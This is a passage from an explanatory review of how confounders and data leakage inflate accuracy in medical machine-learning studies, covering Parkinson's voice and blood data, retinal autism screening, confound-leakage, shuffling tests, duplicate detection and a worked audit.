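Age and sex can still affect results a great deal. *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice* (Brenner, van Alen and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in the mPower smartphone recordings. The researchers removed recordings step by step until the two groups were closer in size and had a similar balance of men and women and similar numbers of people in each ten-year age band. Strict matching would have discarded most of the data, so they set a minimum share to keep, either half or a fifth. The lower minimum allows a closer match.

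Like Ge and colleagues, they discarded recordings at random to see how much accuracy they lost just by having less data. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine in five-fold cross-validation, first with a set of voice features chosen for Parkinson's disease and then as a range over all four feature sets they tried.

| Recordings | Accuracy | Range over four feature sets |
|---|---|---|
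| All, record-wise split | 83% | 77–83% |
| All, subject-wise split | 71% | 65–71% |
| Random half | 70% | 65–70% |
| Matched half | 61% | 58–63% |
| Random fifth | 68% | 64–68% |
| Matched fifth | 56% | 53–57% |

Keeping each person's recordings together lowered the classifier's score by 12 points. Compared with random samples of the same size, matching lowered it by about another nine points when the researchers kept half of the data, and by 12 when they kept a fifth. After the closest matching, the classifier was only slightly better than guessing.

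Some of the drop could come from making the groups more equal in size, but this is probably not the main reason. When Ge and colleagues matched age and sex in the same data, the groups were already equal in size, and the AUROC still fell sharply.

Brenner and colleagues argue that controls should represent clinical practice. A neurologist rarely needs help telling a 65-year-old with a tremor from a healthy 30-year-old, so the matched score is closer to the performance a doctor would get from the model.

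### Two recruitment groups in one blood dataset

Researchers can match people only on information that was recorded. The blood dataset that Datta and Miranda Soberanis used in their feature-selection experiment doesn't record the batch in which each sample was collected. But the raw data file names contain an enrolment code, which the researchers used to sort the 59 people into two recruitment groups.

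| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that include both patients and controls | 18 | 18 |
| Codes that include only one or the other | 22 | 1 |

Suppose a model could detect only the recruitment group and diagnosed everyone in the second row with Parkinson's disease. It would identify 22 of the 40 patients and correctly classify 18 of the 19 controls, giving an AUROC of 0.75. Some of the models that used gene expression, with every selection step done inside the training folds, scored no higher.

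The researchers therefore tested whether gene expression could predict the recruitment group. Across all 59 people, a random forest did so with an AUROC of 0.855. This result is hard to interpret because nearly everyone in the second group is a patient. A model that detected Parkinson's disease perfectly, but picked up no other signal of recruitment group, would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on this task.

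Testing only the 40 patients removes the ambiguity. They all have the same diagnosis, so a model that detects only the disease can distinguish their recruitment groups no better than chance, a score of 0.5. The random forest scored 0.906, with a 95 percent interval from 0.759 to 1.000, so gene expression differs between the groups for some reason other than the presence of the disease.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis call this structure non-biological, but the test does not establish that. The laboratory may have processed the two sets of samples differently, but the patients in one group may also have been older or more severely ill. Either way, a model could use the difference to improve its score without detecting Parkinson's disease.

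To test for a signal beyond recruitment, they predicted the diagnosis while holding the recruitment group constant. Among the 36 people in the first group, half of them patients, the AUROC was 0.838, almost the same as the 0.844 for everyone. Recruitment therefore doesn't explain the whole result. But with so few people, the interval runs from 0.626 to 1.000, so the remaining signal could be weak or very strong. In Sifat and colleagues' walking study, by contrast, the AUROC was much lower within a single clinic than overall.

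The audit also affects how the biological findings can be interpreted. *KAT6A*, one of the genes that the nested selection chose most consistently, fitted an earlier theory about how cells package DNA in Parkinson's disease. A probe for *KAT6A* was also among the 50 that best predicted recruitment group in patients.

### Autism in photographs of the retina

A confounder can produce a perfect score even in a large study. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained and tested networks on 1,890 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 958 children and adolescents. Half had autism, and the two groups had the same average age and proportion of boys. The researchers divided the data by participant and held out 15 percent, about 144 people, for testing. AUROC, sensitivity and specificity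 were all 1.00. With a test set of that size, the lower limit for the accuracy is 97 percent, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

However, the two groups' photographs came from different settings. Kim and colleagues recruited the autistic participants from a hospital's psychiatry department between April and October 2022. For the controls, they used existing photographs that the ophthalmology department had taken between December 2007 and February 2023. According to a passage from the study quoted in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024), staff photographed the autistic participants in a separate, welcoming space and the controls in a general examination room.

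The critique concludes that the networks had learned to recognise the room, and probably the equipment, and it recommends repeating the study with everyone in the same room. It also argues that the score was implausibly high, because doctors miss some cases of autism. A model that really detected the condition should have found at least one undiagnosed child among the 479 controls.

That second argument is weaker than it looks, because the test set had only about 72 controls. If one control in 200 had undiagnosed autism, a group of 72 would most likely include none. The argument about the room is stronger, though the critique doesn't identify what in the photographs revealed the room.

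The paper contains two possible answers. Kim and colleagues knew that most control photographs had panels showing age, sex and examination date, so they cropped a tenth of the image from the top and bottom. They also blacked out each photograph in steps, starting with the least important parts. The AUROC was still 1.00 when only a tenth of the image was left. That tenth contained the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Other researchers had found thinner nerve fibres around the disc in autistic people, so Kim and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of autism.

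But brightness, colour and sharpness affect the whole photograph, including the optic disc. *DeepQuality improves infant retinopathy screening* (2023) describes a network that detected poor illumination from the optic disc area alone, with an AUROC of 0.984. If the networks were detecting the camera or the light, we would therefore also expect their score to stay high after nine tenths of the image was removed.

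The paper's other experiment is more informative. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of network to separate severe from milder autism, using only autistic participants, whose photographs came from the same room and the same seven months. The AUROC was 0.74 when a trained examiner rated severity, and 0.44, no better than guessing, when caregivers rated it in a questionnaire. Grading severity is harder than detecting autism, and these tests used fewer photographs, so lower scores are unsurprising. Still, performance fell from perfect to modest or useless in the experiment where the room and date no longer differed between the groups.

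A researcher could apply the test that Datta and Miranda Soberanis used by training a network on the controls alone to distinguish photographs taken in 2010 from those taken in 2022. If the network could do so from the optic disc alone, the image of the disc would contain information about when it was taken, and the perfect score would no longer be good evidence of a sign of autism.

Others have built on such results. Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD* quotes the developer of another retinal tool, who says that "existing studies have already achieved close to 100 percent accuracy" in recognising autism.

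Preventing such differences is easier than correcting them later. In a study of autism and gene expression in blood, Courchesne's team had the same person draw every child's blood and postponed the draw if the child had a fever, according to The Transmitter. One person also extracted the genetic material from all the samples in the same way.

### How removing a confounder can leak it

Once the data have been collected, researchers often try to subtract the confounder's effect. They fit a straight line that predicts each feature from the confounder, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that this can put information about the confounder into the features.

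In an invented example, a feature is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.40 in people without depression and 0.43 in people with it. When the confounder has only two values, the correction amounts to subtracting each group's average.

| | Feature was 0 | Feature was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without depression | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| With depression | −0.43 | 0.57 |

Before the correction, the feature was almost useless for predicting depression. After it, each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree with three cutoffs can identify exactly who is depressed. If depression is more common in patients than in controls, the tree can use depression to predict the diagnosis. A linear classifier can't do this with one feature, because it has only one cutoff.

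Fitting the correction on the training data alone doesn't prevent the leak, because researchers still have to use each test subject's own depression score to correct that person's features.

In an extreme test of this effect, Hamdan and colleagues treated the diagnosis as the confounder and "removed" it from two yes-or-no features in a heart disease dataset. Before the removal, a decision tree with 117 nodes had an AUROC of 0.74; afterwards, a tree with five nodes had an AUROC of 0.99.

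They found the same problem in a realistic application, recognising attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC rose to 0.86 after they removed the effects of age, sex, education and depression score, and to 0.91 when they removed only the effect of depression score.

A rise like this can be legitimate, because removing irrelevant variation can uncover a real signal. To check, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each speech feature among the 126 people, which destroyed any connection between speech and ADHD. They then removed the depression score from the shuffled features, and the AUROC was 0.84. The information came from the depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis.

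These speech features had many possible values, so the leak must have worked differently from the one in the table. Hamdan and colleagues attribute it to skewed distributions. If a few depressed people have extremely high values on a feature, they raise their group's average, and subtracting that average puts the rest of the group below most people without depression.

Hamdan and colleagues found the leak in decision trees, random forests and neural networks but not in linear models. This fits the results of Rosenblatt and colleagues, whose linear models scored lower after correction. Hamdan and colleagues advise comparing scores before and after the correction and repeating the shuffling test if the score rises. Passing the test doesn't rule out a leak, however. In one of their simulations, the leak depended on how the feature and the confounder varied together, and ordinary shuffling hid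 it by destroying that relation.

Matching avoids this particular leak because it leaves the features unchanged, but it costs data, as in the voice study.

### Testing a finished model for a known confounder

Whichever method researchers choose, they need to know whether it worked. A simple test is whether the model's scores correlate with the confounder, but a sound model can fail it. If patients are older than controls, even a model that detects only the disease will give higher scores to older people.

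The partial confounder test, from Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, takes this into account. Its null hypothesis is

*ŷ* ⊥ *c* | *y*

where *ŷ* is the model's output, *c* the confounder and *y* the true diagnosis. The formula states that, among people with the same diagnosis, the output is independent of the confounder. With age as the confounder, the test works as follows.

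1. Estimate how age is distributed in patients and in controls.
2. Reassign the subjects' ages at random many times, in a way that preserves the relation between age and diagnosis. With two diagnoses, this is roughly the same as shuffling ages among the patients and, separately, among the controls.
3. Calculate how much of the variation in the model's output each set of shuffled ages explains, and do the same for the real ages.
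4. The p-value is the share of shuffled sets that explain at least as much as the real ages.

A small p-value means that the model's output depends on age in a way that the diagnosis doesn't account for. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it avoids retraining, which can take hours for a deep network. Spisak applied the test to models trained on brain connectivity data from 1,865 people and found confounders that nobody had reported. Spisak also found that some models were still biased after common correction methods had been applied.

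A significant result can also have a harmless cause. If older patients are more severely ill, a good model may give them higher scores for that reason. With a few dozen subjects, a result that isn't significant means little, because the test would often miss a real effect.

The test also can't help when the confounder coincides completely with the diagnosis. In the retinal study, all the autistic participants were in one room and all the controls in another, so shuffling the rooms within each group would change nothing and leave nothing to compare. The examination date does vary among the controls, but it would still be hard to test, because a network that gives nearly every control a score close to zero leaves almost no variation for the date to explain.

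### What a new site adds

External validation can reveal confounders that nobody has thought of or measured. In it, researchers test the finished model on subjects recruited elsewhere or later, by other people or with other equipment. A second hospital is unlikely to have a hum only in the room where it records patients, so a network that relies on the hum would do no better than guessing there.

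Performance often falls at a new site, as it did for the best entries in the blind autism competition. The 2023 eye study *An interpretable and interactive deep learning algorithm* reported similar losses. Its system separated abnormal from normal retinas with an AUROC of 0.980 on photographs from its own source and 0.915 on an outside collection. The AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.866 for drusen (yellow deposits under the retina), but only from 0.990 to 0.971 for hard exudates (deposits of fat leaked from blood vessels).

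A lower score at a new site shows that the original score overestimated the model's performance there, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on a confounder. The new site may have different cameras, milder cases or doctors who apply the diagnosis differently.

A score that holds up at a new site is better evidence, unless that site has the same flaw. Healthy volunteers are often younger than people with Parkinson's disease, so a model that detects age could do well at many hospitals. A second hospital that photographed autistic children in a special room and took its controls from old files could reproduce the perfect retinal score. Sometimes the new data aren't fully new, as in the apparent replication of the 2017 study of suicidal thinking.

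A better design is to enrol people who come to a clinic with suspected disease and to record them all before anyone knows the diagnosis. The room, device and date of the recording then can't depend on the diagnosis. Age and sex may still differ between people with and without the disease, but that difference will also exist when doctors use the model.

### When near-perfect accuracy is believable

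Some tasks are easy enough for a perfect score to be real. The system in the 2023 eye study had an AUROC of 1.000, with 100 percent sensitivity and specificity, for myelinated nerve fibres, which appear as a white patch on the retina. Three ophthalmologists had assigned the labels by looking at the photographs, so the answer was visible in the image. The high AUROC for hard exudates in outside data is believable for the same reason.

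When a model relies on a sign that no doctor can see, it helps to calculate how much patients and controls would have to differ for a given accuracy. Suppose the model's scores follow one bell curve in patients and another in controls, with the same spread and averages *d* standard deviations apart. If the groups are equal in size, the best possible accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

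| Distance between the averages | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 69% |
| 2 standard deviations | 84% |
| 3.3 standard deviations | 95% |
| 4.7 standard deviations | 99% |

The average heights of men and women differ by roughly two standard deviations, so guessing someone's sex from their height is right about 84 percent of the time. For 99 percent accuracy, patients and controls have to differ by more than twice as much. Many small differences can add up to this, but only if they are largely independent. For example, a hundred independent features that each differ by 0.47 standard deviations would be enough. Features of one voice or one brain are usually too correlated for that.

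Errors in the diagnoses also limit how accurate a model should appear. If doctors misdiagnose 5 percent of the people in a study, a model that detects the disease perfectly will agree with the recorded diagnoses only 95 percent of the time. A higher score in a large test means either that the doctors made fewer errors than assumed or that the model has learned something that matches their mistakes.

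A comparison between severely ill patients and healthy people can meet both conditions. Advanced Alzheimer's disease visibly shrinks the brain, and doctors rarely confuse it with normal ageing. A model could score close to 100 percent on such a comparison without any flaw in the test, but doctors would have little need for the model. The patients who are difficult to diagnose are those with mild symptoms or with another condition that looks similar. Kim and colleagues compared children with autism to controls who had no psychiatric diagnosis, and they acknowledge that a clinic also has to recognise children who have ADHD or another psychiatric disorder, with or without autism.

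## Tests that reveal an inflated score

A calculation can show that a score is implausible, but finding the cause usually requires the data. Researchers who have the recordings, diagnoses and code can run several tests without recruiting new participants. These tests range from minutes of work to thousands of training runs.

### Change only the split

The most direct test is to run the whole analysis twice, first splitting the data at random by recording and then by person, so that each person's recordings stay together. Everything else has to stay the same, including the number of folds, the features, the range of settings tried and any extra weight given to the smaller group. If the score from the split by recording is clearly higher, having the same people in both the training and test data has probably inflated it.

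Changing anything else can hide part of the effect, which is probably why Datta and Miranda Soberanis found a smaller drop in one of their two comparisons on the 195 Parkinson's voice recordings.

The difference needs a confidence interval, and the calculation has to treat people, not recordings, as the unit. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data:

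1. Save each recording's test score under both splits.
2. Draw people at random, putting each one back after the draw, until the sample is as large as the study. Someone drawn twice counts twice, with all their recordings, and some people drop out altogether.
3. Calculate the AUROC of this sample under each split and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the interval.

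This requires no further training. Both AUROCs in step 3 come from the same people, so an unusual sample affects both, and its effect partly cancels out in their difference. For the model that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease, this interval for the difference in *R*² was less than 0.09 wide. An interval calculated from the averages over folds ran from −0.014 to 0.743, partly because *R*² is unstable in small folds.

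The bootstrap interval is probably still a little too narrow, because it treats the trained models as fixed. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 20 to 80 people in which no model could do better than guessing. Intervals for the AUROC should have excluded 0.5 in about 5 percent of these studies. When Alve resampled people, the intervals excluded it in 10 to 17 percent. Resampling single recordings raised this to 68 to 80 percent, even though the models were trained and tested on different people.

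Comparing the splits does not reveal flaws that both runs share. If the researchers used everyone's diagnoses to select features before splitting the data, or if only the patients were recorded in a room with an electrical hum, both scores are too high and the gap between them may be small. The comparison also doesn't establish what caused the gap, which is why Little could attribute it to underfitting.

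### Shuffling that changes nothing

When a dataset includes few people, the subject-wise score depends heavily on who is in which fold, so researchers should repeat the test with different folds. Shuffling the rows before calling scikit-learn's GroupKFold function doesn't produce different folds. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the voice data ten times, the folds contained the same people every time.

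If a model has no random element, repeated runs on the same split of the data give almost the same score, so the result looks very stable. Across ten different splits of the same people, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.063.

Since version 1.6, scikit-learn's GroupKFold has had an option to shuffle people, but it is off by default, and setting a random seed has no effect while it is off. Datta and Miranda Soberanis instead used a related function, StratifiedGroupKFold, with shuffling turned on. This function also tries to give each fold a similar share of patients, which matters when only eight of 32 people are healthy. A fold of six people chosen at random from the 32 would have a 15 percent chance of containing no healthy person.

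Whichever function researchers use, they can check it by printing the names in each test fold for two repeats and comparing the lists.

### Shuffle the diagnoses between people

A more informative test measures the model's score when there is no disease left to detect. Chaibub Neto and colleagues described it in 2019 for studies with a record-wise split.

1. Divide the recordings into training and test data as in the original study.
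2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's recordings get the same new diagnosis.
3. Train the model on the shuffled diagnoses and test it against the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000, and compare the results with the real score.

A toy example has eight people with two recordings each, one in the training data and the other in the test data.

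| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagnosis | Patient | Patient | Patient | Patient | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| After one shuffle | Patient | Healthy | Healthy | Patient | Patient | Healthy | Healthy | Patient |

Person 5 is healthy but now has the label "patient" in both sets. A model that recognises person 5 learns the false label in training and repeats it in the test, where it counts as correct. A model that recognises everyone scores 100 percent, while one that detects only the disease scores 50 percent, because two of the four people now labelled as patients are healthy.

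The test gives two results. If the shuffled scores centre well above guessing, the model can score by recognising people. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has also learned something that distinguishes the real patients from the real controls. Alve calculates the p-value for this second question as

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real diagnoses) / (number of shuffles + 1)

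The 1 counts the real diagnoses as one of the possible arrangements, so *p* is never zero.

Yagis and colleagues' networks, which were about 95 percent accurate on brain scans with random labels, are an example of the first result.

A model can score slightly above 0.5 on shuffled diagnoses even if it cannot recognise people by their voices. In 34 of the 70 ways to label four of the eight people as patients, the new labels match the real diagnoses, or their exact opposite, for at least six people, so a model could predict the labels from signs of the disease. In their 2017 preprint, Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 20 people who differed only by diagnosis, and the median AUROC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.55.

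### What the phone recordings showed

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, the smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They started with 11 patients and 11 controls who had each made at least 100 recordings. The controls in mPower were younger than the patients, and few women had made enough recordings, so they used only men and matched them by age. They trained one random forest on the voice recordings and another on a task that involved tapping the phone's screen.

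The voice model had an AUROC of 0.952 with the real diagnoses and a median of 0.954 with shuffled ones. It did at least as well in 58 percent of the shuffles as it did with the real diagnoses, so its high score was not evidence that it could detect Parkinson's disease. With a subject-wise split, the model again did no better with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones.

The tapping model could also recognise people, but only 1.4 percent of shuffles matched its real score, so it had learned some sign of the disease too. With a subject-wise split, 5.5 percent of shuffles matched the real score. This is weaker evidence that the model had learned a sign of the disease, as might be expected when it had trained on only 11 people.

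The researchers then repeated the test on larger groups.

| Task | People | Recordings per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 22, 42 and 240 | At least 100, 50 and 10 |
| Tapping | 22, 48 and 290 | At least 100, 50 and 10 |

As the groups grew, the shuffled scores fell, because 240 people are harder to tell apart than 22. The smaller number of recordings per person probably contributed. With 240 people, the shuffled voice scores were still far above 0.5. The real voice score had begun to rise above most of them, but the p-value was never below 0.05 in 30 different splits of the data. For tapping, the evidence that the model detected disease became stronger with more people, especially with a subject-wise split. Underfitting in the small groups could explain that improvement, but not an AUROC of 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses.

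To check that shuffled scores are above 0.5 by more than chance, the preprint compares their median with the spread that guessing would produce. Without ties, the variance of a guessing model's AUROC is

(*N* + 1) / (12 × *N*₁ × *N*₀)

where *N* is the number of test recordings, *N*₁ of them from patients and *N*₀ from controls. With 550 of each, the standard deviation is 0.017, so a median of 0.954 is about 26 standard deviations above guessing. This shortcut can miss weak effects. It missed the simulated shift to 0.55, which a full test detected. But the full test also shuffles the recordings between people, and the researchers had to train 300,000 models for each dataset.

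### What shuffling misses

Shuffling the diagnoses doesn't control for confounders such as age. If patients are older than controls, shuffling breaks the link between age and diagnosis as well as the link between disease and diagnosis. A model that detects only age would then score better on the real diagnoses than on shuffled ones, and would appear to detect disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore matched their subjects first. Spisak's partial confounder test addresses the problem by shuffling the confounder among people with the same diagnosis.

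The simple form of the test also requires all of a person's recordings to have the same label. It does not work for detecting seizures or freezing of gait, where the same person has recordings with and without the event.

A third difficulty arises when the record-wise score is perfect, as it was in the study of autistic children's reaching movements. When Cavallo and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses, the record-wise accuracy was always above 50 percent. The p-value was 0.17, so the test found no evidence that the model had learned anything about autism. But a real sign of autism couldn't have raised the score, because it was already 100 percent. With a subject-wise split, the accuracy was only 75 percent, but the p-value was 0.01, which is much better evidence that the model had learned something about autism.

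Researchers should also shuffle the diagnoses with a subject-wise split. The scores should then average about what guessing would achieve. If they are clearly higher, the test subjects' diagnoses must be leaking into the model some other way, such as through feature selection that used all subjects' data. The test can expose that leak only if researchers repeat the feature selection after every shuffle.

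Every other choice that uses the diagnoses also needs to be repeated after each shuffle. In further simulations, where the data had no real link to the diagnoses, Alve picked the best of eight models and then shuffled the diagnoses for that model alone. The test wrongly found a link in 24 percent of the simulated studies. Repeating the choice of model after every shuffle reduced the rate to 4 percent. Both rates are rough because each comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies.

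Small studies often fail this stricter test even when the signal is real. For one simulated effect, the test was significant in 25 percent of studies with 20 people, 52 percent with 40 and more than 90 percent with 80.

A study of a few dozen people can still pass such a test. Alve tested a model that recognised depression from wrist movements in 23 patients and 32 controls, and its AUROC was 0.928 (p = 0.005). Some of the patients were in hospital, which could affect how much they moved, but the result was still significant without them. On smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom had symptoms of depression, the AUROC was 0.636 (p = 0.17).

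### Train the model to name the subject

Researchers can also test whether their data identify people. They keep the same recordings and record-wise split, replace each diagnosis with a code for the person, and train the same kind of model to predict the code. If there are 40 people with the same number of recordings each, guessing is right 2.5 percent of the time. A much higher score means that a model can recognise people from their recordings.

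Cavallo and colleagues' model identified the right child every time from measurements such as wrist speed, wrist height and how wide the hand was open. The children were reaching for a bottle to put it in a box, pour water from it or hand it to someone.

A model doesn't have to identify people perfectly to inflate a diagnostic score, as the EEG study of depression showed. If the two groups are the same size and mistakes are random, a model that identifies the right person 60 percent of the time would still get about 80 percent of diagnoses right, because about half of its wrong guesses would be people with the same diagnosis. To test a large pretrained network, researchers can leave it unchanged and train a small classifier to identify the subject from its output, as Lin and colleagues did.

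This test shows only what a model could have done. A model trained on diagnoses might rely on signs of the disease even when the data would also let it recognise everyone. The groups may also really differ even when individuals are easy to identify. In the autism study, the subject-wise accuracy was 83 percent for the social task, handing over the bottle, 68 percent for pouring and 60 percent for putting the bottle in the box, which was not significantly better than guessing. A group difference that appears mainly in the social task is easier to attribute to autism than one that appears in every movement, although 40 children are too few to be sure that the tasks differ.

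### Search for copies and recover patient identifiers

Public image collections often contain no patient identifiers, so researchers may not know which images came from the same patient. Combining several collections may also introduce duplicate images. In these cases, researchers have to check whether the same patients or images appear in both the training and test data.

A computer can find identical files in seconds by comparing their checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Copies that someone has resized or saved again need a comparison of the images themselves. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited three public collections of brain-tumour MRI. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculated the correlation between every test image and every training image:

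Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / (√Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × √Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the brightness of pixel *i* in the two images, and *ā* and *b̄* are the images' average brightness. Subtracting the averages makes this measure stricter than the similarity measure Deenadayalan and colleagues used on dementia slices. Vangala and colleagues counted two images as copies if their correlation was 0.98 or more.

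In a collection of chest X-rays with no known copies, used to check the method, the best match for a typical test image still had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.92 in the largest brain collection. High similarity between images of the same body part is therefore normal. Only the brain collection had a second cluster of matches, with correlations close to 1. A popular alternative, which compares 64-bit codes computed from the images, wrongly flagged 93 percent of the X-ray test images as copies.

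To find which images came from the same patient, the researchers traced them to an earlier public release that did include patient codes. That release had 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each.

| | Largest brain collection | Second brain collection | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,600 | 394 | 624 |
| Identical file in the training data | 0 | 88 (22%) | 0 |
| Near or exact copy in the training data | 460 (29%) | 259 (66%) | 0 |
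| Traceable to a patient | 201 | 28 | Not tested |
| Traceable, with another slice of the patient in the training data | 192 (95.5%) | 28 (100%) | Not tested |

The 95.5 percent figure applies only to the 201 images the researchers could trace, an eighth of the largest collection's test data. All 201 show tumours, because the images without tumours came from a source with no patient codes.

The audit also found that 83 percent of the second collection is also in the largest one. A researcher who trains on the largest collection and reports "external validation" on the second is mostly testing on training images. *Dataset Collections* (2026) found that 136 of 253 public datasets of three-dimensional medical images overlapped with another.

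Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and expected accuracy to fall when they removed the 460 copies from the test data. Instead, average balanced accuracy rose by about one percentage point. They suggest that the copies may have been no easier to classify than other images, that the networks may not have memorised single images, or that the task may have had easier shortcuts. The training data still contained other slices from the same patients. A test can therefore be flawed even if its score doesn't fall when copies are removed.

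A simple model that used only file information, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9 percent, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The networks were not given this information and scored between 83 and 98.9 percent, but they could still have picked up traces of each source in the pixels, such as blurring from resizing. Training a model on file information alone takes minutes, and a high score is a warning that patients and controls come from different sources.

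Identifier checks can miss a patient who appears in both the training and test sets, because one person can have several codes in a merged archive. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) searched 95,129 brain scans with checksums and a network trained to match scans of the same person. It found 1,316 groups of identical scans and another 1,275 groups of scans that human reviewers judged likely to come from the same person.

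Training and test sets that share no patients can still overlap in other ways. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found no shared patients in one pair of training and test sets of tissue images, but every test patient came from an institution that was also in the training data. A search for duplicate images may also miss copies that have been altered in certain ways. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* suggests testing the search by altering images in known ways and counting how many it finds.

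### Score known and new people separately

When only some test subjects are also in the training data, researchers can score them separately from the rest. A higher score for these subjects suggests leakage, but they may simply be easier to diagnose. To check for this, researchers need to score both groups with a second model that trained on none of the test subjects.

In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used this design with a public dataset of photographs of the back of the eye. Many studies split this dataset by photograph, so a patient's left eye may be in the training data and the right eye in the test data.

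The researchers took 500 test patients and added photographs of the left eyes of 362 of them to one model's training data. They removed photographs of 362 other left eyes, so the training set stayed at 4,664 photographs. The second model trained only on other patients. Both models classified the right eyes of the 362 patients and both eyes of the remaining 138. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over eight diagnostic categories and three repetitions.

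| | 362 patients, other eye in the first model's training data | 138 patients new to both models |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Second model | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Difference | +0.012 | −0.004 |

The first model was better only on patients it had trained on. Subtracting the difference between the two models on new patients from their difference on known patients gives an estimated leakage effect of 0.016, corrected for any general difference between the models. The effect was positive in all three repetitions but ranged from 0.007 to 0.029. The researchers tested significance in only one repetition, where even the first model's advantage on known patients was not significant (*p* = 0.17).

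A small effect is plausible here. The model had trained on only one other photograph of each known patient, among thousands from other people. Recognising the patient often didn't reveal the diagnosis either, because about half of the recorded diseases affected only one eye. In a voice study where each person has 50 recordings that share one diagnosis, a model has far more opportunity to score well by recognising the speaker.

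This test does not detect a confounder that known and new people share. It also needs enough new people to give a reliable score.

### A worked audit

Suppose researchers report that a network recognises a disease from voice recordings with 100 percent accuracy. They have 50 recordings from each of 15 patients and 15 controls, and they shuffled all 1,500 before five-fold cross-validation. Training one network takes a minute. The results below are invented.

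1. **Count the people.** This takes no training. A guessing model would get all 30 people right about once in a billion tries, so pure guessing is not the explanation.
2. **Search for copies.** The search finds 12 recordings that someone saved twice. Without the copies, accuracy is still 100 percent, so they were not the only cause. A model trained on file length, file size and recording format, with people kept apart, is 52 percent accurate. An obvious difference in file format is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though the room or the microphone could still be.
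3. **Name the speaker.** Five networks, one for each fold, name the right person for 98 percent of the recordings. Identity alone would then give the right diagnosis for about 99 percent. This removes no explanation, but it shows that the network could have reached almost 100 percent without detecting the disease.
4. **Score known and new speakers.** The researchers hold out six people at a time and train on 40 recordings from each of the other 24. The five networks correctly classify all the remaining recordings of the people they know, but only 64 percent of those from new people. The same networks produced both scores, so the gap can't come from a subject-wise split having produced worse networks.
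5. **Change only the split.** Ten different subject-wise divisions take 50 networks. After averaging each person's scores, the researchers get 20 of 30 people right, compared with 30 of 30 for the record-wise split. Resampling people gives an interval of 17 to 50 percentage points for the difference. An unlucky choice of test subjects is therefore not a good explanation for the drop.
6. **Shuffle the diagnoses with a record-wise split.** With 199 shuffles, this takes 995 networks, or about 17 hours. Accuracy is 100 percent in 150 of the shuffles, so the p-value is 151/200, or 0.76. The original score is no longer evidence that the network detects the disease.
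7. **Shuffle the diagnoses with a subject-wise split.** Repeating all ten divisions for each of 199 shuffles takes 9,950 networks, or almost a week. The shuffled scores centre on 50 percent, so there is no sign that the diagnoses are leaking by another route, such as feature selection. In 14 shuffles, the network gets at least 20 of 30 people right, which gives a p-value of 15/200, or 0.075.

The audit explains the 100 percent score but not the 67 percent accuracy that remains, which could be due to chance, a weak sign of the disease, or a difference in age or recording room. More computing on the same 30 people is unlikely to settle this. If the true accuracy is 67 percent, testing the finished network on about 70 new people, half of them patients, would have roughly an 80 percent chance of showing that it is better than guessing. To rule out room and age as well, the researchers would have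 to record everyone in the same place and match the two groups by age.

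## How common the problem is and how to judge a published study

An audit like this one needs the recordings and the code, which readers of a published paper rarely have. Racz and Csukly examined 95 papers for *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) and found shared code for only three. Most readers have to judge a score from the description of the methods, so it helps to know how often such studies are flawed.

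### Surveys of published studies

Several teams have read large numbers of papers and recorded how each one tested its model. Saeb and colleagues and Brookshire and colleagues did this alongside their experiments, looking for subject-level leakage. Racz and Csukly also looked for features selected using every subject's data. Two reviews focus on Parkinson's disease. *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease* (Tabashum, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) covers papers from January 2020 to April 2021, and *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) draws on a search for papers from 2020 to March 2026.

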